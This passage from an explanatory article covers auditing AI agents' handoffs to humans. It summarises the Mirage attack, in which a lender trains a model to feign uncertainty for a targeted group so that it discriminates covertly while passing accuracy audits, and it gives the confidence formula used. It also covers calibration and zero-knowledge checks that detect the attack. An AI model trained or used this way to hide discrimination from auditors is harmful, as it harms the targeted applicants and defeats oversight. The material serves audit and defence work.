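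Now suppose that a service receives 10,000 cases a month, of which the agent keeps 7,000 and hands off 3,000. The operator audits 400 from each side and gets these results:

- Of the 400 kept cases, 20 were wrong. The error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1% to 7.6%, which means roughly 220 to 530 errors a month.
- Of the 400 silent attempts, 200 were right. The interval is 45% to 55%, far below the 75% threshold, so these handoffs were worthwhile on average.

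An audit of 100 silent attempts would have been enough for the second conclusion, with an interval of about 40% to 60%. The first estimate is harder to improve, because halving its margin of error takes four times as many reviews. The rate of rare, dangerous errors is even harder to estimate. If the 400 reviews of kept cases find none, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 52 a month.

The operator can review more of the cases it worries about if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that 700 of the kept cases are refunds and the operator reviews 200 refunds and 200 other cases. If 20% of the refunds and 3% of the others are wrong, the raw error rate in the sample is 11.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the kept cases gives 4.7%.

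If a review takes as long as a handoff, auditing 400 kept cases adds about 13% to the staff's work on 3,000 handoffs. Checking silent attempts takes less time because a human solves those cases anyway. The audit also provides the evidence about kept cases that was missing from the system Saketos and colleagues studied.

Silent attempts work best when the task is a single decision, such as approving a loan. In a conversation, nobody can tell how the customer would have replied to the agent's next question. For longer tasks, a developer can let the agent continue in a copy of the company's systems, though a simulated customer would have to replace the real one.

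The operator should draw the audit sample itself, after the agent has decided whether to hand off, because a vendor that knew which cases would be audited could handle them more carefully. The operator can also ask human agents to write down a proposed solution before some of their transfers. This takes time and may prompt them to solve the case after all, so it is a better measure of their ability than of their usual behaviour.

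### An operator that feigns uncertainty

A dishonest operator can also use handoffs to turn people away. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model report low confidence in their cases and sends the applicants to a slow, demanding review. Many give up, and the lender's records make the discrimination look like caution.

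The researchers showed that this is technically possible with an attack they call Mirage. The lender first trains an ordinary model and then trains it further with two different goals. For most applicants, the model still learns to give the right answer with appropriate confidence. For the targeted group, it learns to spread its confidence almost evenly over the possible answers, with a small extra share ε for the right one. If there are C possible answers, the model aims for a confidence of

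ε + (1 − ε)/C

in the right answer. With two possible answers and ε at 0.2, this comes to 60%. A lender that hands off everything below 75% would then send nearly the whole group to review.

The attack leaves the model's answers as accurate as before, so an auditor who checks only accuracy will miss it. In the loan test, the attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted money for home improvements. The model was right about 93.6% of them before the attack and 93.7% afterwards.

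The proposed check looks at calibration instead. An auditor sorts the model's predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. In an honest model the two should be close. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. The table shows four of the researchers' tests. The last column gives the gap in the bin where the attack put the targeted group.

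| Task | Targeted group | Share of cases | Overall accuracy, before and after | ECE in percentage points, before and after | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay? | Under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 | 11 points |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 | 9 points |
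| How old is the person in a photo? | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 | 33 points |
| What kind of thing is in a photo? | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 6.6, 18.2 | 58 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed in any of the tests, while the calibration error at least doubled. But the photo models had larger calibration errors without the attack than the loan model had with it, so a single error limit would not work for every kind of model. The auditor also needs to check each bin separately. The loan model's average error after the attack was under three points, which could easily pass as ordinary imprecision, but the gap in the affected bin was 11 points.

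The gap was even larger for the targeted applicants. The model was right about 94% of them, but its target confidence for them was 60%, a gap of 34 points. The bin probably also contained people whose cases were genuinely uncertain, which would have lowered the average gap.

A lender may refuse to show an auditor its model, or may substitute an honest one during the audit. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove its model passes without revealing how the model works. The lender first commits to one model, so that it can't swap in another during the check. It then runs that model on the auditor's test cases and proves that each confidence figure came from it. Finally, it proves that the gap in every bin is below an agreed limit.

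The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, so 1,000 applications would take about seven minutes. For the model that guesses ages, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photo. At that rate, 1,000 photos would take nearly four days. Large language models are far bigger than either, so the method currently suits small models that make one kind of decision.

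A failed check doesn't prove fraud, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate further. A dishonest lender can make the attack harder to spot by raising ε, but this also raises the targeted applicants' confidence, so fewer of them fall below the threshold.

The biggest weakness is the choice of test cases. When the researchers removed members of the targeted group from the test data, the attack became much harder to detect. A random set of 1,000 loan applications would contain only about 22 people from the targeted group, so an auditor who suspects discrimination should include more people from that group. The lender shouldn't choose the data, because it could leave out members of that group.

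Each test case also needs a known outcome, which may not exist for loans. If the lender has driven away most applicants in a group, nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The auditor may have to use records from other lenders, whose customers could differ.

An honest operator could use the audit of handed-off cases described above to find the same fault. If 50 silent attempts for one group had an average confidence of 60% and 47 turned out to be right, the model would clearly be underrating its answers for that group. The cryptographic method is useful when an outsider has to check an operator that doesn't want to reveal its model.

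Both methods can also catch the opposite abuse, in which a vendor inflates its agent's confidence so that the agent keeps cases it should hand off. But neither would catch a lender that leaves its model alone and uses a different handoff threshold for each group. The lender could set the threshold at 99% confidence for groups it doesn't want and 75% for everyone else, and the model would still pass the calibration check. The auditor therefore also needs to see each group's threshold, how long its members waited for a review and how many eventually got a loan.
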